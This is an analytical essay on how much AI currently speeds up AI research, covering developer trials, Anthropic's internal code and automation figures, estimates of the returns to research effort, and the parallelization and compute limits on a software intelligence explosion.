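METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Returning developers finished 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits finished 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. But some developers refused to join because they would have to do half of their work without AI, and many who joined held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the estimates are likely to be too low. METR decided to change the design because of this selection problem.

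In a later METR survey, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. They didn't have to give up AI for half their tasks, but no one timed their work.

Researchers can also count what developers produce. He et al. (2026) studied 802 developers and found 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Some of the extra code may go into better releases rather than more of them. Still, coding activity alone would suggest a much larger effect on finished products.

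### Code at Anthropic

The companies that build the strongest models also use them most heavily, so results from ordinary developers may not apply to AI laboratories. Anthropic has published the most about its own work. The newest figures come from the documents it filed to sell shares to the public, reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

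| Period | Share of code that Claude wrote | Code per engineer, compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | low single digits | about the same |
| Second quarter of 2026 | more than 80% (May) | 8 times |
| Third quarter of 2026 | more than 90% (September) | more than 45 times |

The last two rows may not be fully comparable, because the eightfold figure is for a typical engineer and the later figure is an average, which a few people running many agents could raise. If both are right, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter.

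If Claude wrote 90% of 45 times the old volume, the other 10% would still be 4.5 times as much code as an engineer produced in 2024, when people wrote nearly all of it. But Anthropic's engineers are not typing 4.5 times as much as before, because the company says they increasingly direct and review Claude's work. The discrepancy arises partly because Claude's share is "more than" 90%, and partly because, as Anthropic explained in June, the remainder includes automatically generated code and some of Claude's own work that the company's tracking misses. The volume of code is now only loosely related to human effort.

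Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) adds that the filing doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The filing also doesn't give the share of Claude's code that goes into use without human changes. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that no outside party has verified several of its operating figures. These figures are also advertising for Claude Code, the programming agent Anthropic sells.

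A year earlier, people had disagreed about the same percentage because they counted different kinds of code. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed that AI was already writing 90% of the company's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share of merged code (code added to the company's main body of software) closer to 50%. The share came closer to 90% only if one counted all code that was at all useful, including scripts run once and thrown away.

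Anthropic accepts that an eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it also polled 130 employees from its research teams about their output with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median estimate was about 4 times as much output. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on even without AI, which sensibly excludes work that people take on only because AI makes it easy. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR found that developers overestimate their gains.

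### How much research AI leads

Writing code is only part of research. In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which covers the 378 categories of model development mentioned earlier. Anthropic's models read the company's internal records, including Slack messages, and rate how much of the work AI does in each category.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the Epoch AI scale used for the ratings. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above, and none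 was at AL5.

These shares don't translate directly into a speed-up, because the index doesn't record how much human time each level saves. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the shares are shares of working hours. People spend a tenth of the old time on the 26% that Claude leads, half the old time on the 64% where it collaborates, and all of the old time on the other 10%. Total time falls to

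0.026 + 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.446

of what it was, so the same staff get through about 2.2 times as much work. If Claude only collaborated on that 26% as well, the figure would be 1.8. In this example, the headline change from nothing led to a quarter led raises output by just 23%. The time saved by ordinary collaboration matters more, and Anthropic has published no measurement of it.

The index also suggests that the poll's estimate may be too high. Chan and colleagues estimate that Claude led about 1% of the work in March, the same month for which staff reported a fourfold increase in their output. If a tenth of the work still took as long as before, people would have had to do the rest in a sixth of the time to reach that figure, while closely directing Claude on nearly all of it. That is possible, but it would be a large speed-up to get from collaboration.

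OpenAI's *Research acceleration* showed that the company's agents finish about a third of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. In September, a person had to intervene in more than half of the tasks of that length that the agents completed successfully. Helping can take anywhere from a minute to an afternoon, so these figures also don't measure how much time the agents saved.

Naam sees no clear improvement over time in OpenAI's chart of these results. Anthropic has reported clear improvement in its own programming sessions. On the most open-ended problems, Claude's success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, reaching 76% in May 2026, although another copy of Claude judged which sessions succeeded.

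Both trends depend on which tasks staff choose to give the model. If they give a better model harder problems of the same length, its success rate can stay flat even as it becomes much more useful. If they learn which problems it handles well and stop giving it the rest, its success rate rises even if the model hasn't improved. A fixed set of tasks would remove this difficulty, but over time the tasks would become less like the work staff do.

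### From output to progress

The figures so far measure research effort. Anthropic has also assessed the rate of progress, and found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI, according to its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document on capabilities and safety that accompanies the model).

METR found that Anthropic's benchmark index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with an interval that includes two. The index rises for any reason that models improve, including more computing power and more staff, whereas Anthropic was looking for acceleration caused by AI. METR's finding and Anthropic's can both be right if AI caused only part of the speed-up in the index.

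The result also doesn't rule out large gains for individual researchers. Suppose that staff really did produce four times as much, but this only doubled the pace of algorithmic progress because experiments also need computing power. If algorithms account for half of overall progress, as Lifland and Jurkovic assumed for 2024, overall progress would be 1.5 times as fast. That speed-up would be important but hard to detect in a few months of noisy benchmark scores.

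### The quality of the research

AI speeds up research less if the research it does is worse. The most favourable result on quality comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. Two human researchers and a group of Claude agents each studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The humans closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and shared their findings, closed 97%.

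The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, about ten times as long as two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 of computing, which is cheap if the result is useful. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents much vaguer goals in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 investigated research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors had their own work to compare with, but the task is closer to a researcher's job than a contest with a fixed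 score is.

The evidence from peer review is slightly more favorable. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that produced an idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed review at a workshop of a leading conference. Workshops usually accept work that the main conference would not.

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement inside ordinary projects. It found 129 moments in researchers' sessions with Claude when the person had taken an unproductive direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. A copy of Claude that could see how each session turned out compared the models' answers with the person's choice. Claude Opus 4.5's answer was better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's was better 64% of the time.

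The people had made poor choices in all 129 cases, so their choices were easy to improve on. The rise from 51% to 64% still suggests that the models' judgement is getting better. But in another 127 cases, where the person's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so a researcher who always followed the models' advice would often replace a good decision with a worse one.

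### Twelve times the horizon

The 50% task horizon on METR's timed tasks rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is about 3.6 doublings in a year. If research effort had doubled each time, a laboratory with the same staff would have been doing roughly 12 times as much research by the end of the year.

The evidence suggests that each doubling of AI capability speeds up AI research by much less than a factor of two. The next table converts each main estimate into a rise in research speed per doubling of the horizon, assuming that AI added nothing to research at the start. Since Anthropic puts the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at an hour and a half instead of an hour, the last column repeats the calculation with three doublings.

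| Estimate for 2026 | Total rise | Rise per doubling, from one hour | Rise per doubling, from 1.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, low end | 1.4 times | 10% | 12% |
| METR's survey, high end | 2 times | 21% | 26% |
| Anthropic's poll | 4 times | 47% | 59% |
| Anthropic's code per engineer | 8 times | 79% | 100% |

The least believable row is the one in which research doubles each time capability does. It uses Anthropic's horizon and its eightfold rise in code, and Anthropic itself considers that rise an overstatement. The 47% is probably too high as well. The poll was about Mythos Preview, whose horizon was at least 16 hours, and counting four doublings lowers the rise per doubling to 41%. It would be lower still if AI already made researchers 20% more productive in early 2025. A reasonable reading is that each doubling of the horizon went with a rise of somewhere between 10 and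 40% in what a researcher got done.

The comparison is loose in several ways, and uncertainty about the horizons is one of the smaller problems. A 20% error in one horizon, as large as METR's correction in March 2026, would change the twelvefold growth to about tenfold. The output figures are less reliable, because three of the four rows rely on people judging their own productivity. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to what its employees have. Those evaluators could check such figures against project records.

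Hiring can make the evidence look closer to the claim than it is. Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, or about 2.7 times a year. Multiplying that by an uplift of two to four gives a 5- to 11-fold increase in total research effort in a year. The top of that range is close to twelve. But much of the increase came from hiring people who would have added to research even if the models hadn't changed. The claim is about what AI adds, so testing it requires a comparison with the number of staff held fixed.

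The amount of AI each person uses has also grown enormously. Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Since April, its monthly value has exceeded the company's spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. As in the earlier example, more AI labour can raise research effort without any change in the horizon. Some of the measured uplift must come from running more AI, but no company has published the figures needed to separate this from the effect of better AI.

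Cunningham and colleagues raise the same objection to productivity surveys. They still use reported uplift for a rough estimate that one more point on the Epoch index raises research productivity by about 9%. They would like a randomized trial that gives some researchers a more capable model than others. In a note for METR, two of the same authors call the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in their model.

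Slow adoption, by contrast, makes AI's effect look too small. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, with a horizon twelve times as long as a year before, Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research and development. Six months later it led 26%. Newer models account for some of that rise, but staff also had to learn what to delegate, and the company had to build systems to run agents in large numbers. By August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A survey in early 2026 could not have measured the benefits of methods that people had not yet adopted.

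A constant delay would postpone the gains without changing the rise per doubling. If companies are catching up, output will temporarily grow faster than we would predict from horizons alone. The rise per doubling may also have increased during the year, which the average would hide. In Kokotajlo's figures for coding, for example, each doubling of the horizon adds more than the last. For both reasons, the past year's rise per doubling is a better guide to the situation in early 2026 than to the next year.

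### Why the gains shrink

There are several reasons why a task can go 52 times as fast when the laboratory's overall progress has not doubled. The most basic is Amdahl's law, under which the work that isn't sped up limits the overall gain. If work like Anthropic's training-code exercise made up a tenth of all research and went 52 times as fast, research as a whole would go 1.1 times as fast. Even if such work made up half of all research, the whole would go just under twice as fast.

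Speeding up one step can also make another step take longer. Suppose an engineer used to spend four hours writing a change to the code, and a colleague spent an hour reviewing it. If AI writes eight changes in those four hours, human review takes eight hours instead of one. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and it now has Claude review every proposed change. When the company tested this reviewer on past code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's public website. If people stopped reviewing changes, some of the time saved would go into fixing the bugs that Claude missed.

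Much of the additional work is also worth less than the work people did before. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but Anthropic gives it as an example of work that would not have happened otherwise. The fixes have some value, but they should not be counted as four years of research. Counts of code include all such work at full weight, which helps explain how they can rise 45-fold.

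Measures of output can mislead when the mix of work changes, even if all the work is useful. Suppose a researcher splits her time equally between coding and deciding what to try, and her coding becomes ten times as fast. If each project still needs both in the old proportions, she finishes 1.8 times as many projects. If she keeps spending half her time on coding, she produces ten times as much code but makes the same number of decisions. Counting her code would therefore give a tenfold gain, although she may be no closer to the results she wants.

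Something like this seems to be happening at Anthropic. The company describes a rapid increase in new ideas, initiatives, tools and simulations, far more than it can pursue. Producing them faster would add little until it can also test more of them.

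## Diminishing returns to research effort

Doubling a laboratory's research effort usually less than doubles its progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work (λ in the research equation) and use up the easy ideas (β).

Duplication increases with the number of people working at once. Suppose a field has 100 equally promising experiments, and each team picks one at random without telling the others. Fifty teams will cover about 40 of the experiments, 100 teams about 63, and 200 teams about 87. Doubling from 50 teams to 100 therefore yields 1.6 times as many results (λ = 0.68), while doubling again to 200 yields only 1.37 times as many (λ = 0.45).

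The loss of easy ideas depends instead on how much the field has already found. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with AI systems that write research papers. At first, one system writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling requires 6 papers and the one after that 18, they take 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If they require 3 papers and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and if that pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into the first eight months.

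Progress speeds up if each doubling of AI capability takes less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it takes more. Ideas get harder to find in both cases.

### Eighteen times the researchers

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from outside AI. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They count researchers by dividing semiconductor companies' research spending by the wage of a skilled worker.

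Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) compare chips with other fields in a working paper of the same title. They define research productivity as the growth rate per researcher and assume that λ is one, so the returns to research, r, equal 1/β, shown in the last column below. Where the paper has two versions of a calculation, the table shows both.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r |
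|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Sales of US public companies | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −4.4% or −7.3% | 3.8 or 6.3 | 0.3 or 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% or −9.9% | 4.5 or 7.2 | 0.2 or 0.1 |

Research productivity has fallen faster for chips than for the economy as a whole because chip density has doubled so many times. Yet chips have by far the lowest β, and each doubling of density raises the effort needed for the next by only about 15%. In the whole economy, each doubling of productivity multiplies by more than ten the effort needed to keep growing at the same rate.

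Research productivity has risen in some cases. In one version of the cotton calculation it rose by 1.3% a year, and in cancer research it rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell. Research in a young field may get easier before it gets harder, which could matter for AI methods that are only a few years old. Still, research productivity fell in more than 85% of the companies in the sample. A later study by Böing and Hünermund, cited by Nintil, used the same method outside the United States and also found that ideas were getting harder to find.

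Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder" in the title of Bloom and colleagues' paper, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so it is not surprising that doubling their density again takes more people than the first doubling did. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, and suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. That is the right question for an intelligence explosion, because the feedback loop accelerates only if each doubling takes less time than the last.

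Even after full automation, AI software would fall far short of the break-even point if it resembled crops or the whole economy, but it would easily pass that point if it resembled chips. However, the r of 5 for chips is too high to apply directly to AI labour. As Chan and colleagues point out, research spending pays for equipment as well as people, and r is lower when only labour increases.

### Estimating r from two growth rates

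When technology doubles at a steady pace, growing research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the research equation, this means that E^λ grows as fast as A^β, so

λ × growth rate of E = β × growth rate of A

and therefore

r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of E

Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled a little over four times. That is about five doublings of density for each doubling of effort, as in the table.

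In estimates of r for AI software, the numerator is usually the growth rate of training efficiency. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. For the same growth in research effort, a halving time of 5 months gives an r 2.8 times as high as a halving time of 14 months.

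The denominator is harder to measure because nobody has a count of the people whose work improves AI. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill instead counted published research in each field for their 2025 estimates, which Chan and colleagues use. Forethought collects older estimates by Epoch AI and adds a rough one of its own for algorithms in general.

| Field | Stand-in for research effort | Central r | 90% range |
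|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Epoch AI) | researchers in the field | 0.8 | not given |
| Linear programming (Epoch AI) | researchers in the field | 1.1 | not given |
| Computer vision (Epoch AI) | researchers in the field | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | published research | 1.26 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (Ho and Whitfill) | published research | 1.2 or more | 0.4 to 2.7 |
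| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | published research | 1.89 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Algorithms in general (Forethought) | US programming jobs and degrees | about 4 | not given |

Most of the central estimates of r are above one, but only the range for language models excludes values below one. Computer chess has the best data on progress, because Elo ratings record programs' strength each year, whereas the other AI fields have little more than an average growth rate. Chess is also the field with an r below one, so the most reliable data give weaker support for an explosion than the data from other fields. Forethought considers chess less relevant to today's AI than image recognition, which is reasonable.

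The estimate for language models also depends heavily on the stand-in used for research inputs. Ho and Whitfill tried a second one, based on OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Efficiency doubled about 1.6 times a year, staff 1.2 times and spending on computing power 1.9 times. They weighted computing power at two thirds, roughly its share of the research budget. Total inputs then doubled about 1.66 times a year, which puts r at 0.96, just below break-even. If staff were the only input, r would be about 1.3.

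### Seventeen months to a tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues work out what such estimates would mean once AI does all AI research. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They also assume that research effort is proportional to software quality, so e = 1. The rate of progress is then proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39.

Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, since 1.31 multiplied by itself 8.5 times is about ten. The paper takes 4.5 months for the first doubling, a recent estimate of how long training efficiency takes to double through better software alone. Rounding up to nine doublings gives

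4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The arithmetic is correct, but a λ of 1.40 is strange. It means that doubling the number of researchers produces 2.6 times as much progress, whereas duplicated work should keep λ at one or below. Larger groups could be more productive per person because they exchange more ideas, a possibility considered in a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer that Bloom and colleagues mention. A more likely explanation is that the data cannot separate λ from β. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge this problem and hope that the ratio between them is still reasonably accurate.

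The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference λ − β. This difference is 0.39 with the published values, and if r stays the same, it shrinks as λ shrinks. The next table repeats the calculation with other values, keeping the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| λ | r | Months until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
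|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 17 | about 370 times |
| 1 | 1.39 | 23 | about 4,000 times |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 44 | about 15 million times |
| 1 | 1.07 | 91 | about 2 quadrillion times |
| 1 | 1.89 | 15 | about 130 times |
| 1 | 3.2 | 11 | about 30 times |

The first three rows have the same r, but the time to a tenfold speed-up ranges from under a year and a half to almost four years. The last three rows use the low end, centre and high end of the range for language models. At the low end, progress accelerates, but software would have to become about two quadrillion times better before progress was ten times as fast. The value of r would almost certainly fall below one long before that. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually drop below one as software approaches physical limits, and that nobody knows how far away those limits are.

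The starting speed matters as much as r. The paper gets seventeen months by assuming that AI takes over all the research and that progress at first continues at today's pace. But it also estimates that the AI workforce would be equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a possible tenfold error in either direction. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write) in a day. The paper divides that by the half a million or so tokens that AI models produced, in one set of tests, on research problems lasting up to eight hours.

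If a company went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million, effort would rise 10,000-fold. Under the equation, progress would immediately become about 400,000 times as fast if λ = 1.40, or 100 times as fast if λ = 0.5. Chan and colleagues avoid such results by starting their calculation at today's pace, which is cautious but leaves out the largest single change in research effort. Forethought guesses that full automation would cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling took one month instead of 4.5, the tenfold speed-up would arrive in under four months.

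If progress starts fast, software could improve dramatically even without an explosion. In Forethought's example with r = 0.7, the first doubling takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows from the beginning, yet software becomes about 30 times better in less than a year.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden later estimated about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year.

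### Why r could be lower

The estimates come from years when computing power grew enormously, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger experiments, or from ideas that only work on larger computers. Chan and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the transformer design brings large savings when training uses a lot of computing power but fairly small ones when it uses little. If computing power had stayed at its 2012 level, the transformer would have looked like a much smaller advance.

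Each new scale of hardware may also have given researchers a fresh supply of easy ideas. Nobody can tune a training method for a computer that doesn't exist yet, so the first people to use a much larger one find many simple improvements. In an explosion driven only by software, the hardware stays the same and this supply runs out. Forethought therefore lowers its best guess for r in this case from 1–4 to 0.5–2, a range that extends well below the break-even value of 1.

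The size of this reduction is a judgement. A direct estimate would need data from a period when research effort grew but computing power didn't, and modern AI has had no such period.

### Why r could be higher

Most estimates measure only how efficiently developers train the basic model. They leave out improvements made after that stage, such as further training on particular skills, better prompts and better scaffolds. Forethought cites an analysis which found that, on particular tasks, a single such improvement was often worth more than a fivefold increase in training computing power. These gains multiply the gains from better training, and Forethought thinks they could raise r by up to a factor of two. The correction is smaller if the count of researchers also leaves out the people who found these improvements, because the estimate then undercounts both research output and research input.

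Forethought suggests another factor of two for new capabilities, which efficiency measures don't fully capture. ChatGPT was much more useful than the model it was built from, but efficiency figures capture little of that progress. The two corrections explain most of the gap between the measured values, roughly 1 to 2, and the upper guess of 4. Both are reasonable guesses, but they are as large as the differences between the fields in Ho and Whitfill's data.

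Tadepalli's point that many mediocre researchers cannot replace one brilliant one also suggests a higher r. But Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency. If A measured intelligence instead of efficiency, its growth rate would be lower, and so would the estimate of r.

### Errors that could go either way

Counting researchers in a single field can bias estimates of r in either direction. Language models rely on residual connections, which pass information past some layers of a network and drew on work in computer vision. A count of language researchers leaves out the people who did that work, which biases the estimate only if their number grew at a different rate. Suppose efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year and the number of language researchers doubles once a year, which gives an r of 1.5. The true r would be 2 if the whole workforce,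 including neighbouring fields, doubled every 16 months, and 0.75 if it doubled every six months.

Ho and Whitfill think counting the missing researchers would probably raise their second estimate of r, since universities have grown more slowly than AI companies. That is plausible, although the companies may produce most of the ideas that work at large scale.

Another problem is that the estimates of r use how efficiently models train, while the number of AI researchers that a company can run depends on how efficiently trained models run. More efficient training can produce more capable AI researchers instead of more of them, so Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency. They call this assumption potentially questionable, and note that nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for the two kinds of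 efficiency.

### A ceiling on parallel research

Even if r is well above one, the standard equation may fail if AI makes the workforce grow very quickly. Economists tested such equations on research and productivity that grew by a few per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues suggest that duplication is worse when research effort doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. An intelligence explosion would double research effort many times within a year, so a λ estimated from decades of gradual growth is probably too high.

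Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds it implausible that adding enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, as the standard equation allows. He gives the example of a robot factory whose engineers could not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of them there were, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and then build on the results. In the earlier example of 100 experiments, a million teams would still produce only 100 results until somebody thought of new experiments.

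Trammell adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning anything that helps many researchers work on a problem at once, such as software that lets a team of AI agents work on the same project. At any moment, the scarcer of research effort and this technology limits progress.

Growth after full automation then depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with research effort, the standard forecast holds. If it improves faster than AI technology as a whole but more slowly than research effort, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. In this model, an r above one is still necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient.

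AIs that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies can start with everything their colleagues know, without years of training, and they can easily share code and experimental records. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. But copies of one model share its blind spots. He suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Today's AIs are much less varied than human researchers, though developers could eventually make them more varied.

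The argument is convincing that a ceiling exists, but it doesn't establish how high the ceiling is. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than the difficulty of coordinating them has, so we can learn little about the ceiling from historical data. If a laboratory could usefully employ ten million AI researchers at once, progress might become extremely fast long before the ceiling mattered.

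### Experiments that could settle it

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model faster, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. It is hard to tell the effect of duplicated work from the effect of running out of easy ideas, because a larger group also uses up ideas faster. One way to separate them would be to compare 100 agents working for one day with ten agents working for ten days from the same starting point. Both groups do the same total work, so if the larger one achieves less, it is because its members worked at the same time.

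He also suggests studying the history of past improvements to such a training program. If each improvement works without the others, a large group could have found them all at once. If many work only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in sequence.

Ho and Whitfill want experiments on the other weak points. A laboratory could give randomly chosen researchers larger or smaller computing budgets and compare how much each group improves the software, which would separate the effect of computing power from that of research effort. It could also test whether methods that work in small training runs work in large ones, and retrain older systems on newer data to find out how much of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data. If most of it does, they would consider a software explosion less likely, although AI can also help to produce and filter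 data.

These experiments have limits. A contest to train a small model has a clear score and quick feedback, so agents may be easier to coordinate there than in research with vaguer goals. Few organisations can test whether a method works at the largest scale, because that requires as much computing power as a leading company's biggest training run.

AI companies already have some of the missing evidence. Chan and colleagues argue that a better estimate of r requires figures on how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. They want governments to consider requiring standard reports on AI research.

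## Limits set by compute and by waiting time

In an explosion driven by software alone, researchers would share a fixed supply of experimental compute, new models would train on the same hardware as old ones, and each training run would still take time. Cunningham and colleagues treat experimental compute, training compute and the compute that runs AI researchers as separate bottlenecks, any of which could weaken the loop.

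### Researchers and experiments

Researchers usually test an idea for improving AI by training a model with it. A laboratory with many researchers but few chips can put more thought into which tests to run. How much that helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and experimental compute. Tadepalli instead uses σ for substitution between AI and human labour, since his model leaves out experimental compute.

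Suppose labour and compute have equal weight at the start, and then labour grows while compute stays fixed. The table shows how many times larger the laboratory's research input (labour and experiments combined) becomes.

| Growth in labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 2.0 | 32 | 330 |

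At σ = 0, each experiment needs a fixed amount of labour, so additional researchers have nothing useful to do. At σ = 0.5, they can improve the experiments, but research input can at most double. At σ = 1, every doubling of labour raises research input by 41%, and research input has no upper limit.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for an explosion after full automation. If σ is above one, progress accelerates when λ is greater than β, as in the standard equation. If σ is below one, fixed compute caps research input, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as technology improves. In that case, a constant human staff could set off an explosion without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

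### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how much AI companies' compute per employee changed with the cost of researchers relative to compute. When researchers become relatively more expensive, a company that can easily replace them with compute will increase its compute per employee more. The data cover 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024 from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

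Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and compute per employee rose even faster than its relative price fell. This gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour could replace experiments fairly easily.

But as models grow, a test near full scale needs more compute too. So in a second version, Whitfill and Wu count how many training runs of the largest current size a company could do with its research compute. The price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, so they read the result as roughly zero. With a thousand times as much labour, the first version gives 330 times the research input and the second gives no increase.

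The second estimate is based on very little data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of full-size experiments constant by assumption. The estimate then depends only on how headcount changed with prices after accounting for training compute. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed.

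The ratio of experiment compute to training compute is uncertain even for a single company. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume in one calculation that training takes a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute. Experiments would then use nine times as much compute as training, instead of a third as much.

The steady growth of task horizons suggests that algorithmic progress has not slowed much, which is another reason to doubt a σ of zero. If full-size experiments were indispensable and their number had stayed constant, research input would have been flat for a decade, and algorithmic progress would have slowed as ideas got harder to find.

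The first estimate is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently, their estimate of σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but a ceiling exists only if σ is below 1, as it is in the second calculation. The ceiling might hardly matter in practice, because with equal weights and a σ of 0.89, research input could still grow roughly 300-fold before reaching it.

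Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed and consider it unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. That seems right, since data from four companies and one assumed ratio are not enough to settle the question.

### Getting more from the same chips

Small experiments may predict the results of large ones. If tests at a thousandth of full size do so reliably, the compute for one full-size run is enough for a thousand of them. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their model, but point out that a constant factor changes neither σ nor the conditions for an explosion. It raises the number of useful experiments only once. To remove the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that the tests could keep getting smaller. Some good ideas, like the transformer, would still look poor in small tests.

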